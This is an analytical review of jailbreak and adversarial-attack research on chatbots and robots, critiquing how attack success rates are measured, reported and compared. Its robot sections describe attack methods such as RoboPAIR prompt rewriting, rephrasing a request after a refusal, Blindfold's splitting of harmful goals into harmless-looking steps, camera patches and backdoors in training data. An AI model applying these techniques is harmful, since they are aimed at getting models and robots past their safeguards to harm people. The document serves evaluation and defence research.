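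### When every attack scores 90 percent

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes good results from better ones. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts saturation of ability tests at the point where a critical mass of models reaches about 90 percent accuracy. Attack tests can also saturate if the target is easy to break.

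GPT-4o seems to have reached that point. Of the 30 attacks that *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt, 11 had published success rates between 92 and 100 percent on this model. Fifty requests would be too few to rank these 11, because a difference between two attacks would have to exceed 8 percentage points to be statistically significant. GPT-3.5 Turbo is no better as a target. When *Jailbreak Foundry* ran all 30 attacks on it, each succeeded on at least half of the requests, and several succeeded on all of them.

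Researchers kept testing attacks on GPT-4o after stronger models were available. Nine of the 30 attacks come from papers dated September to December 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. *Jailbreak Foundry* lists the most recent GPT model in each paper's main results, and for these nine attacks that model is GPT-4o eight times and GPT-4.1 once. The researchers may have avoided GPT-5 because their attacks did poorly on it. They may equally have finished their experiments before August, or wanted results that they could compare with older papers.

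### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* compared ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Its 30 attacks had an average success rate of 78.8 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5 percent on GPT-4o, 71.4 percent on Qwen3-14B (an open model from Alibaba), 29.5 percent on GPT-5.1 and 9.1 percent on GPT-OSS 120B. The last three models all date from 2025, so a recent model is not necessarily hard to attack.

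Some attacks had very high success rates even though the averages were low. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded, but two variants of an attack called JAIL-CON succeeded 90 and 94 percent of the time. On GPT-OSS 120B, half of the attacks never succeeded and only five reached 20 percent, but one called Mousetrap reached 82 percent. Luck can't explain a rate that high, because even with only 50 requests, a result of 82 percent would put the true rate at 69 percent or more.

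The 82 percent matters to an attacker who knows about Mousetrap, but the 9 percent is more useful for judging whether a typical published attack still works. The 15 attacks that scored zero cannot be ranked on this model, just as those near 100 percent cannot be ranked on GPT-4o.

Results on an old model don't reliably show which kind of attack will work best on a new one. On GPT-4, attacks that adjust their prompts according to the model's replies had an average success rate of 71.5 percent, while attacks that draw many candidate prompts and keep the best averaged 45.0 percent. On GPT-5.1, the first kind averaged 26.8 percent and the second 50.9 percent. Individual attacks vary even more between models. One JAIL-CON variant succeeded on every request against Qwen3-14B and on none against GPT-OSS 120B, so a team could report almost any success rate for it by choosing which model to test.

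Some teams do report results for models on which their attacks rarely or never worked. The PAIR paper lists success rates of 4 percent on Llama 2 and 0 percent on Claude 2 in the same table as its 88 percent on Vicuna.

### Inflated or out of date

A success rate is inflated if it was too high for the model the researchers tested. It is out of date if it was right for that model but people now apply it to newer ones. The way to tell the two apart is to rerun the attack on the original model, which *Jailbreak Foundry* did before testing newer ones. The table shows the attacks for which it reports individual results on GPT-5.1.

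| Attack | Original target | Published rate (%) | Rebuilt, original settings (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0 | 86.0 | 0 |
| AIM | GPT-4 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 0 |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 0 |
| AIR | GPT-4o | 95.0 | 100.0 | 78 |
| JAIL-CON, first variant | GPT-4o | 79.0 | 78.1 | 90 |
| JAIL-CON, second variant | GPT-4o | 92.0 | 90.6 | 94 |

*The original tests of AIR and JAIL-CON used JailbreakBench requests. All the GPT-5.1 results are for AdvBench requests.*

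TAP's published rate may have been a few points too high, but that error would be small compared with the drop from 86 percent to zero. In the equal-budget tests described earlier, however, TAP succeeded on 50 percent of requests on GPT-5 within 20 calls, so the model version or the details of the setup must matter a great deal.

Newer models might also do well on AdvBench because it was in their training data. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, note that many benchmark datasets have ended up in the text used to train models. This contamination raises scores on knowledge tests, but it could lower attack success rates if developers have trained a model to refuse the benchmark's requests or to recognize published jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench team released its jailbreak prompts partly so that developers could train on them.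 Such training can improve a model's score without making it more robust, which is partly why Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret.

Some of the drop between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 may therefore reflect familiarity with a list that has been public since 2023. It is hard to know how much. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, no single method detects every type of contamination, and a dataset that tests clean today may not stay clean. Running the same 30 attacks on GPT-5.1 with unpublished requests of similar difficulty would be a more direct test. If the average success rate were well above 29.5 percent, the AdvBench figure would be too low an estimate of attackers' success with their own requests.

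## Negative results and what their absence can show

Researchers have published several large studies in which attacks failed, so null results can get into print. Researchers rarely report small failures, such as a new prompt template that never worked, and nobody knows how many there have been. The statistical tests that other fields use to detect missing studies hardly work on attack success rates. Still, arithmetic shows that publishing only the lucky results cannot make an attack that works half the time look like one that works 95 percent of the time.

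### Strings that did not transfer

The developers of GCG reported that a string computed on a few open models would also jailbreak other models, including commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this claim on 13 open models. They computed three strings on each of three sets of Vicuna and Guanaco models from the original paper, using 25 AdvBench requests. They measured how much each string raised the attack success rate on a model above the rate for plain requests, counting any fall as zero.

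The strings worked on some models, such as MPT-7B, but the average gain in attack success rate was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Strings did not transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction. Even three strings computed directly on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points.

The models that resisted had all received safety training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Other models, including Vicuna, had only learned to imitate good example answers. These models refused most plain requests, but the strings broke them easily.

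Meade and colleagues reproduced some of GCG's reported results, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't accuse GCG's developers of reporting false results or claim that transferable strings don't exist. They object that most runs fail to find a good string for the better-trained models, and that strings from one set of source models don't work on most other models. They also used a stricter judge than the original word list and cut responses off at 64 tokens (a few dozen words), so they may have missed harmful content that came later.

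### Images that did not transfer

Many chatbots also accept pictures, and an attacker can compute a picture that makes such a model answer harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) hoped to find pictures that would also work on models not used to compute them, as GCG's strings sometimes do. They tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built themselves.

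A picture computed on one model always broke that model but had no effect on any other, even one that shared its language model or image-processing component. The team then computed a picture jointly on each of three groups of eight models. Each picture broke every model in its group and none outside it.

The team found transfer only between almost identical models. When two models differed only in some extra training data, a picture computed on the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The score on the first model was about 87.5 percent. Pictures computed on eight near-copies of a target worked almost perfectly on most targets. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out transferable pictures, and that a different way of computing them might have changed the findings.

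Their appendix also lists 18 earlier papers on image attacks and what each reported about transfer. Four found transfer, four found none, two had partial or mixed results, and eight gave no result either way. The list is not exhaustive, and some of the attacks had aims other than jailbreaking. Still, the four negative results show that researchers publish some of their failures. The eight papers with no result are harder to interpret, because the researchers may have tested transfer and left it out, or never tested it.

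In one of the positive results, Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that attack pictures transferred between models. Schaeffer and colleagues are not sure why their own results differ, but suggest several reasons. Niu and colleagues judged answers with a list of refusal words, so nonsense could count as a success, and they did not report how often the models answered harmful requests without the picture. Their success rate of about 25 percent on one model was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own models with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent that model the prompt from a published example of successful transfer, without any picture, it gave almost the same answer as in the example.

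In a later paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for why strings sometimes transfer between models and pictures mostly don't. They argue that models trained on similar text respond to words in similar ways but store information internally in different forms. A string changes the words that every model reads, while a picture, in the models they studied, acts more like a direct change to one model's internal numbers, and the same change has a different effect in another model. They also note that a second team had independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks.

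They prove a simple version of this. Take two networks that always give the same output but whose internal representations, each a list of H numbers, are randomly rotated relative to each other. Suppose an attacker finds the best small change to the first network's representation and applies it to the second. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, has an average size of about

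√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2 percent, and it is equally likely to push the output in the right or wrong direction.

The experiments agreed with this. Gupta and colleagues computed strings on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. A single string could succeed on anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the target. They also got pictures to transfer, but only between models whose internal representations were closely aligned. The null result was therefore correct for the models in the study, but too broad if read as a rule about all pictures. (The models that control robots also take in pictures, and attacks on them raise the same question.)

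### A search with the failures counted

The *AI Security Leaderboard* is unusual because it reports how many attacks its team tried. In June and July 2026, the team tested flagship models from four companies with 1,500 attacks, each a combination of known techniques. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

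| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If the team had published only its successes on Gemini, readers would have seen 249 universal jailbreaks and none of the 1,251 attacks that fell short. Because the team included the failures, readers can see that a random combination worked 1.8 percent of the time and an expert's combination worked 46 percent of the time. Without these rates, readers could not have told how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak, although the reported successes would still have been real.

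Claude and GPT could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks despite their zeros. An attack counted only if its measured success rate reached 75 percent, so one that broke 40 percent of the requests would not have counted. The team also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The judges missed 23.6 percent of real jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample. At that rate, an attack would need to succeed on about 98 percent of requests to reach the threshold. But the hundreds of attacks that passed on Grok and Gemini suggest that the judges missed fewer successes when an attack was strong.

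Finding zero universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks also doesn't rule out rare ones. If those attacks are representative of all possible combinations of techniques, up to 0.3 percent of the combinations could be universal, at 95 percent confidence. There are more than 100 million combinations, so that could mean around 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### A healthy record or a few exceptions

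These studies show that teams can publish failures and that other researchers may build on them. Papers about successful attacks also include failures, such as PAIR's 0% success rate on Claude 2.

But the two transfer studies had advantages that most failures lack. Meade and colleagues tested a famous claim, so a negative result was newsworthy. Schaeffer and colleagues are closer to the ordinary case because they tried to build an attack and could not, but they needed dozens of models to make the failure convincing. Both teams also had positive findings to report, one about weakly trained models and the other about near-identical ones. A team whose new template fails on one commercial model has none of these advantages and may have career reasons to move on to other work.

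Small failures are also harder to interpret. An attack may fail because the model is robust, or equally because the code has a bug, as some of the rebuilt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* did before they were repaired. Readers need evidence that the attack was working. Schaeffer and colleagues had such evidence because their images always jailbroke the models they were optimized against. The leaderboard team had it too, because the same 1,500 attacks often worked on Grok and Gemini.

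The published failures are therefore probably atypical of failures in general. They are good evidence that null results about well-known claims can be published, but we can infer very little from them about how many ideas researchers abandoned.

### How other fields look for missing studies

In medicine and psychology, researchers often pool many studies of the same question in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise ones. They can then check whether the pattern of results suggests that some studies are missing.

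A funnel plot shows each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, while small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak results went unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

A p-curve shows the distribution of only the statistically significant p-values. If the effects are real, very small values such as 0.01 should be more common than values just below 0.05. If there is no effect, the curve should be flat. A pile-up just below 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant.

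Rosenthal's method, the fail-safe N, asks how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a conclusion. Each of k published studies has a value Z, which measures how many standard errors its result lies from no effect. The combined value is the sum of the Zs divided by √k. Hidden studies that average zero leave the sum unchanged but increase the number of studies, so the combined value falls. It drops to 1.645, the usual bar for a one-sided test, when the number of hidden studies is

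N = (ΣZ)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Ten studies with a Z of 2 each would need 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138, hidden studies. The weak point is the assumption that hidden studies average exactly zero. If researchers publish the high results, the ones they leave behind will average less than zero, and fewer of them will be enough.

### Why these tests hardly apply to attack success rates

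Few attack papers report the statistics that tests for selective reporting need. Machado and colleagues found that 10 percent of 40 papers used statistical methods. According to their appendix, half of those papers used the methods for something other than variation in success rates. The remaining two reported precision and recall, which do not produce p-values. A p-curve drawn from these 40 papers might have no points.

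Some more recent studies report uncertainty:

- *Automating Deception* (2025) gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each of its success rates.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models in pairs and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. It did not correct for making 21 comparisons, but chance alone should produce only about one false difference.
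- *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* compared attacked conversations with controls, as a clinical trial would. The unsafe outcome occurred in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and 4 of 108 controls.

Readers can estimate the standard error of a one-shot success rate from the number of requests, so a funnel plot is possible in principle, but it would be hard to read. Many teams use request lists of the same few lengths, which would put most of the points at the same few heights. The standard error also depends on the success rate. With 50 requests, it is 7.1 percentage points at a rate of 50 percent but only 3.1 at 95 percent, so the highest rates would look the most precise even without selective reporting.

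The larger problem is that the attacks differ. In a meta-analysis of one drug, an empty corner of the funnel plot is suspicious because the studies all estimate roughly the same effect. Attack papers test different methods on different models, with different judges and numbers of tries. Even for a single attack, such as the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues scored with several judges, a weighted average of the rates would be meaningless.

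The fail-safe N is the number of hidden null results needed to make a combined effect statistically nonsignificant. Suppose ten papers each report success on 40 of 50 requests with an attack and 2 of 50 without it. Each result has a Z of about 7.7, so the fail-safe N is nearly 2,200. That confirms that some jailbreaks work, which nobody disputes, but it does not show whether the typical success rate is 80 percent or 40 percent.

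No formal meta-analysis of attack success rates appears to exist as of December 2026. Researchers have instead classified attacks in reviews or rerun a selection of them under common conditions. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge" security review, sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defenses and criticizes the field's reliance on narrow measures such as the success rate. Reruns are more useful for comparing published attacks than pooling their reported success rates, but they cannot include unpublished attacks.

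Medicine has another way to find missing studies. Researchers register many clinical trials before the trials start, so outsiders can look for ones that never reported results. Attack researchers have no such register, so outsiders have no list of attempts to compare with the published papers.

### What luck and selection can add

One can still calculate how much selection could inflate success rates under given assumptions. Suppose many teams each test an attack with a true success rate of 50 percent, using 50 requests and one response per request. They publish only if the measured rate is above 60 percent, which means at least 31 successes. About 6 percent of the teams will get that many by luck, and their published rates will average 64 percent.

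That is a serious exaggeration, and it would require about 16 unpublished failures for each published study, but it is still far below 95 percent. The chance of a team getting 48 or more successes out of 50 is about one in 900 billion, so no realistic number of hidden attempts would produce such a result. Luck matters even less with larger test sets. With 200 requests, only about one team in 500 would pass the bar, and the published average would be 61 percent.

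Luck matters more when the attack is strong. If the true rate is 80 percent and teams publish only results of at least 90 percent, about 5 percent of teams will publish, and their published rates will average 91 percent. So luck could make a good attack look nearly perfect. The reruns in *Jailbreak Foundry* suggest that this was not typical of the 30 attacks it covered.

If one test gives a success rate of 50 percent and a published test gives 95 percent, something other than luck must differ between them. Allowing five independent tries per request, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would be enough, since this would break 97 percent of the requests if all were equally hard. A lenient judge or an easier list of requests could also account for much of the gap. Readers can check for all of these if the published paper describes them.

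Publishing only the most successful attack need not inflate its reported rate when the attacks really differ in effectiveness. If 19 ideas each succeed on 10 percent of requests, one succeeds on 95 percent, and only that one is published, its rate will be accurate and other teams will reproduce it. The average for all 20 ideas is 14 percent. Hidden failures could therefore be very common without making any published rate too high, as long as readers treat each rate as a fact about one attack and not as the likely result of the next idea.

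### How much a null result is worth

How much a missing null result matters depends on how much it would have told us. In Kaur's earlier example, 520 clean prompts barely change the odds when the harm rate in question is 0.1 percent (a likelihood ratio of 0.77). At 1 percent, they multiply the odds of the safer hypothesis over the riskier one by about 14.

Kaur turns this around to find how many clean prompts a test needs. To bring the likelihood ratio between a harm rate of p and one of p/2 down to a chosen value t, the number of prompts must be at least

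n = ln t / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

| Shift in the odds toward the safer hypothesis | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence. A test of this size therefore provides good evidence about failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but not about those that happen once in 10,000. Kaur recommends publishing the upper limit instead of just saying that the test found no harmful outputs.

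These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and many lists contain near-duplicates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation of the results within a group. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274. The result that favored the safer hypothesis by 14 to 1 would then favor it by only about 4 to 1. (Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation.)

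Failed attacks by people require even more care to count. When an expert tries a series of prompts, changing each in light of the last reply, the whole series is one trial. To repeat the trial, someone must start again without using what the expert learned. An afternoon of 76 failed wordings is therefore closer to one null result than to 76.

Kaur also wants a positive control, which measures how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the weakness. Without that rate, readers can't judge how much a failure shows. Kaur says companies often build suitable models but almost never report the rate. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

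The scarcity of published failures is weak evidence of how often attacks fail, because few failures would appear in print whether nearly every attack worked or most failed and went unreported. Kaur proposes that companies register their safety tests in advance, stating the kinds of harm they will test for, the rates they could detect and the criteria for a decision. If attack researchers did something similar, the number of registered attempts without a published result would give a first estimate of how many results are missing.

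## Attacks on robots

Researchers also report success rates near 100 percent for attacks on robots. The strongest of these results are probably real, but they come from few trials, mostly in simulators. Some of the rates also count a robot's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

### Two kinds of robot and four kinds of success

Some robots use a language model as a planner. The model turns an instruction into a plan, often a list of function calls for actions such as walking or picking something up, and conventional software carries out the plan. An attacker has to get past the model's refusals, as with a chatbot.

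A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs a robot's movements directly. For a typical robot arm, each output is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. Most of the VLA attacks discussed here put a printed pattern in front of the camera or tamper with the training data to make the arm freeze or miss its target, rather than trying to get past a refusal.

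Papers on robots therefore use "success" in at least four ways:

- The model writes a harmful plan.
- The system accepts a harmful command and does not block it.
- The robot completes the harmful act.
- The robot fails at the task its owner gave it.

A model may often write harmful plans that the robot rarely completes. A robot can also fail at its task without doing anything an attacker would want.

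### Thirty-five successes in thirty-five trials

The best-known result comes from *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), which adapted PAIR, a prompt-rewriting attack on chatbots, for use on robots. The adapted attack, RoboPAIR, tells the attacking model which functions the robot has and adds a checker that scores whether the resulting code would run. Each trial allows up to ten rounds of rewriting.

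"Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots" tested the RoboPAIR attack on Nvidia's Dolphins self-driving model, a Jackal ground vehicle with GPT-4o as its planner, and the Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each robot, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each action five times.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
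|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second request with less detail | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

*Successes out of 35 trials. The Go2 figures for PAIR and RoboPAIR are for prompts developed against GPT-3.5.*

A perfect score in 35 trials does not mean that the true rate is 100 percent. When all n independent trials succeed, the lower end of the exact 95 percent confidence interval is

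0.025^(1/n)

The lower limit is 90 percent if all 35 trials are independent. If five tries at the same action always turn out alike, there are only seven independent results, and the lower limit is 59 percent.

The results with weaker methods suggest that 59 percent is the more realistic limit. Plain requests worked five times on Dolphins, each time for ignoring a stop sign. PAIR succeeded five times on the Jackal, each time for covert surveillance. Both limits also depend on treating the seven actions as a random sample of what an attacker might want, but Robey and colleagues chose them and used the same seven for the Jackal and the Go2.

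The three perfect scores also measure different things. An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, without any car moving. An attack on the Go2 counted only if the robot physically performed the action, although for the bomb-delivery task this meant walking a short distance and sitting down.

The simple methods provide the stronger evidence. After a refusal, the team asked again without the details that made the request harmful, and this worked in 101 of 105 trials. RoboPAIR's largest lead over this method was three trials out of 35, too few to show that it is the better attack. The simpler method is also fixed, with no rounds of rewriting, so there is less room for tuning and its high rate is less likely to be the product of a long search.

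Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks such as RoboPAIR are necessary. They conclude that robots of this kind are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". They explain that harm depends on the surroundings. Walking forward, for example, is harmless unless someone is in the way. A model that has learned to refuse harmful text may not recognize the danger in an ordinary movement. Still, "unaligned" seems too strong, because the robots carried out only nine of the 105 plain harmful requests.

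### Plans that robots don't carry out

More recently, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboPAIR and four other attacks on 300 harmful household instructions in a simulator, with GPT-4o as the planner, and counted how often the harmful outcome occurred. Without any added safeguard, RoboPAIR led to the harmful outcome 50 percent of the time, and the other attacks ranged from 32 to 55 percent.

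The robot, the tasks and the definition of success were all different, so this result does not show that the original 100 percent was wrong. The simulated robot also completed only 65 percent of safe tasks. If the harmful tasks were about as difficult, an attack that got past the model every time would have scored around 65 percent, which is not far above the 50 percent reported. The main results don't include harmful requests made without the attack, so it is unclear how much of the 50 percent is due to the attack.

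The gap between planning and doing can be much wider. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave five vision-language models harmful instructions in the same household simulator and recorded refusals, complete plans and successful executions separately. For requests to harm a person, the Qwen model wrote a complete plan 52.9 percent of the time, but the simulated robot carried one out only 0.2 percent of the time. The robot would therefore appear dangerous or nearly harmless depending on which figure a paper reported as its attack success rate.

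Poor task execution in general can't explain a gap that large, since the same model executed 64 percent of harmless tasks. The simulator may not support many of the harmful actions. Liu and colleagues mention unsupported actions and object states as a cause of failed executions. If that is the reason, the 0.2 percent figure is weak evidence about physical robots, which have no such limits on what they can hit or spill.

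They then applied six published jailbreaks to the harmful instructions. On average, the jailbreaks made all five models less likely to produce a complete harmful plan. For Qwen, the rate on requests to harm people fell from 52.9 to 5.9 percent. Refusals rose for four of the five models in every category of harm. Yet the paper describes refusals as having fallen significantly and concludes that the models are highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. The averages could hide one or two jailbreaks that worked well, but they don't support that conclusion. (One other figure is doubtful. The results list GPT-4o as executing 11.33 percent of requests to harm people, while the text names a different model, at 4.44 percent, as the highest.)

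The gap was smaller in a physical test. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Blindfold, an attack that breaks a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless. In a test of 20 harmful commands on a robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner, the system accepted 18 and the arm carried out 12.

The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of commands that were accepted, which was 18 of 20 (90 percent). Its "task success rate" is the share of accepted commands that the arm completed, which was 12 of 18 (67 percent). Of all 20 commands, 12 (60 percent) ended in the intended act. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 36 to 81 percent.

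The team used props for safety, including a toy in place of a person and water in place of a toxic liquid, but told the planner they were real. They also gave it the objects' coordinates so that perception errors would not dominate the results. A robot that had to find its own target might have completed fewer than 12 commands. Huang and colleagues call these trials case studies and rely mainly on their simulations.

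The simulations also show how the definition can change which model looks more vulnerable. In one comparison, Blindfold got past the safeguards 98.1 percent of the time on Phi-4, a small open model, and 93.2 percent on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o completed 77.6 percent of the accepted tasks and Phi-4 only 46.9 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives completed harm in 72 percent of attempts on GPT-4o and 46 percent on Phi-4. The model that accepted slightly fewer harmful commands was the more dangerous one, because it was better at carrying them out. (Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 60.3 to 74.5 percent for completed tasks across all models, which fits neither figure.)

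### Ordinary failures counted as attacks

Many VLA papers define the attack success rate as one minus the robot's task success rate. This counts ordinary failures as successful attacks, and current robots often fail without being attacked. A useless attack on a robot that fails 40 percent of the time will have a reported success rate of 40 percent. Requests that a chatbot answers without any attack inflate the rate in the same way. Researchers can remove the ordinary failures by dividing the task success rate under attack by the rate without an attack and subtracting the result from one. This gives the share of otherwise successful tasks that the attack ruined.

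The most useful data come from *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025), which reran existing attacks on three VLAs. The original researchers had mostly tested only one of these models, OpenVLA. All three models performed simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

Some attacks were much weaker on other models than on OpenVLA. TMA, which computes a patch to place in the camera's view, had a success rate of 100 percent on OpenVLA, 55 percent on SpatialVLA and 25 percent on π0-fast. The success rate of RoboGCG, which adapts the GCG string attack to robots, fell from 79 percent on OpenVLA to 7 percent on SpatialVLA and zero on π0-fast. The team counted a RoboGCG trial as a success only if the arm stood still throughout, so the attack may still have had some effect on π0-fast. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model encodes movements. OpenVLA encodes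 them using 256 fixed bins, which they think makes it easier to attack.

Backdoor attacks worked far better across models. In these, the attacker tampers with part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever a trigger, such as a red mug, appears. The two existing backdoor attacks had success rates above 90 percent on every model, except for one version that fell to 74 percent on SpatialVLA. But this is not transfer in the usual sense, because the attacker has to insert the backdoor into each model during training, so someone who can only put an object in front of a finished robot cannot use this kind of attack.

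The paper also reports how often the backdoored models succeed when no trigger is present, so readers can compare the rates for attacks that aim only at task failure with ordinary failures. UADA and UPA are two other patch attacks, and BadVLA is one of the backdoors.

| Model | Failures with no attack (%) | UADA (%) | UPA (%) | TMA (%) | BadVLA, red mug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8–12 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 98 |
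| SpatialVLA | 39–43 | 39 | 44 | 55 | 98 |
| π0-fast | 22–25 | not tested | not tested | 25 | 99 |

*The failures with no attack are for models that carry a different, inactive backdoor.*

The high attack success rates on OpenVLA are almost entirely due to the attacks. On SpatialVLA, UADA and UPA have success rates of about 40 percent, but the robot fails about that often without an attack. The same is true of TMA on π0-fast. After correction for these baseline failures, TMA's drop from 100 percent on OpenVLA to 25 percent on π0-fast looks more like a drop from 100 to nearly zero.

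The comparison is imperfect because training a backdoor into these models may have made them slightly worse. If the unmodified models fail less often, the patches did have some effect. Li and colleagues themselves warn that it is hard to tell whether an attack or the model's own limits caused a failure.

Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, is judged by a much stricter standard, because the robot must carry out a particular sequence of movements that the attacker chose. An ordinary mistake can't count as a success. The attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on OpenVLA, 52 percent on SpatialVLA and 48 percent on π0-fast. These rates are lower than those of the older backdoors, but they measure control over the robot, which is harder to achieve than disruption.

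### Attacks on physical robots

Two 2026 papers provide good evidence that patches and objects can disrupt real robot arms. In the first, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) mounted a printed patch, 18 centimeters on each side, near a robot arm running OpenVLA. They ran two tasks 50 times each with and without the attack. Success fell from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on the other.

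Chance can't explain drops of 50 and 60 percentage points in samples of this size. The paper defines attack success rate as one minus task success, which gives 88 and 92 percent but also counts runs that would have failed without the patch. The patch caused 83 and 86 percent of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, so the definition adds only about five points here.

The same paper also shows that patch attacks work better when the attacker has seen more of a run in advance. In simulation on OpenVLA, UADA averaged 24 percent success when the attacker had seen the first ten frames and 56 percent with 40 frames. Li and colleagues had measured 100 percent on the same type of model.

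In the second paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues put a small ball with a computed texture in view of two VLAs, RDT and Pi0. The abstract reports that the ball reduced average task success by 31.2 to 39.9 percent, which is easy to misread because these are percentage points. RDT's success rate on the harder version of the tasks fell from about 33 to 2 percent, a drop of 31 points. One could also report the same result as the ball ruining 94 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, or as an attack success rate of 98 percent, but the last figure includes the 67 percent of runs that failed without the ball.

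On a real two-armed robot, the ball reduced task success from 43 to 18 percent for RDT and from 60 to 28 percent for Pi0. The paper also reports "transfer rates" of 81.4 and 82.2 percent, which are the real drop divided by the simulated drop. For example, success on one task fell 32 points on the real robot and 39 in simulation, and 32/39 is 82 percent. One sentence in the paper wrongly presents these rates as drops in the robots' success rates. Both models lost a little over half of their successes on the real robot, rather than the four fifths that sentence implies.

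Two details weaken this evidence. The team chose 13 of the simulator's 50 tasks partly because the models did well on them, so success rates had further to fall. The team also reports no test with an ordinary ball, which might have distracted the robot too. However, a ball optimized only to make the arm's motion jerky lowered simulated success by just 8 to 12 points, so the presence of a ball probably explains only a small part of the effect.

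The ten transfer rates, for five tasks and two models, are also surprisingly uniform, all between 79 and 84 percent. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of physical trials, but with 100 per condition, chance alone should scatter these ratios by more than ten points in either direction. Another team should repeat the physical test before anyone relies on the 80 percent figure.

Other results carried over less well from simulation to physical robots. On a physical arm running π0-fast, Li and colleagues found that an earlier backdoor with a visual trigger worked 20 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in simulation. TMA reached 42.5 percent, up from 25 percent in simulation. But the arm running their own backdoored model failed 40 percent of its tasks without a trigger, so TMA's apparent improvement may only reflect that real arms fail more often than simulated ones.

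Researchers who develop these attacks give several reasons why results from simulation may not hold on real robots. Yang and colleagues list printing errors, changing light and camera calibration. Huang and colleagues say that a command with exact coordinates has to match what the robot sees, which the attacker can't know.

A further explanation is that some earlier patches may have overfitted to one model and scene, as Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. They noticed that some of these patches had come to look like the robot's own gripper, while others had abstract shapes peculiar to the model that produced them. They tried the earlier patches on a newer version of OpenVLA that normally succeeded on 98 percent of tasks, and it still succeeded on 41 to 69 percent. With their own patch, which targets features that different models share, it succeeded on 6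 percent.

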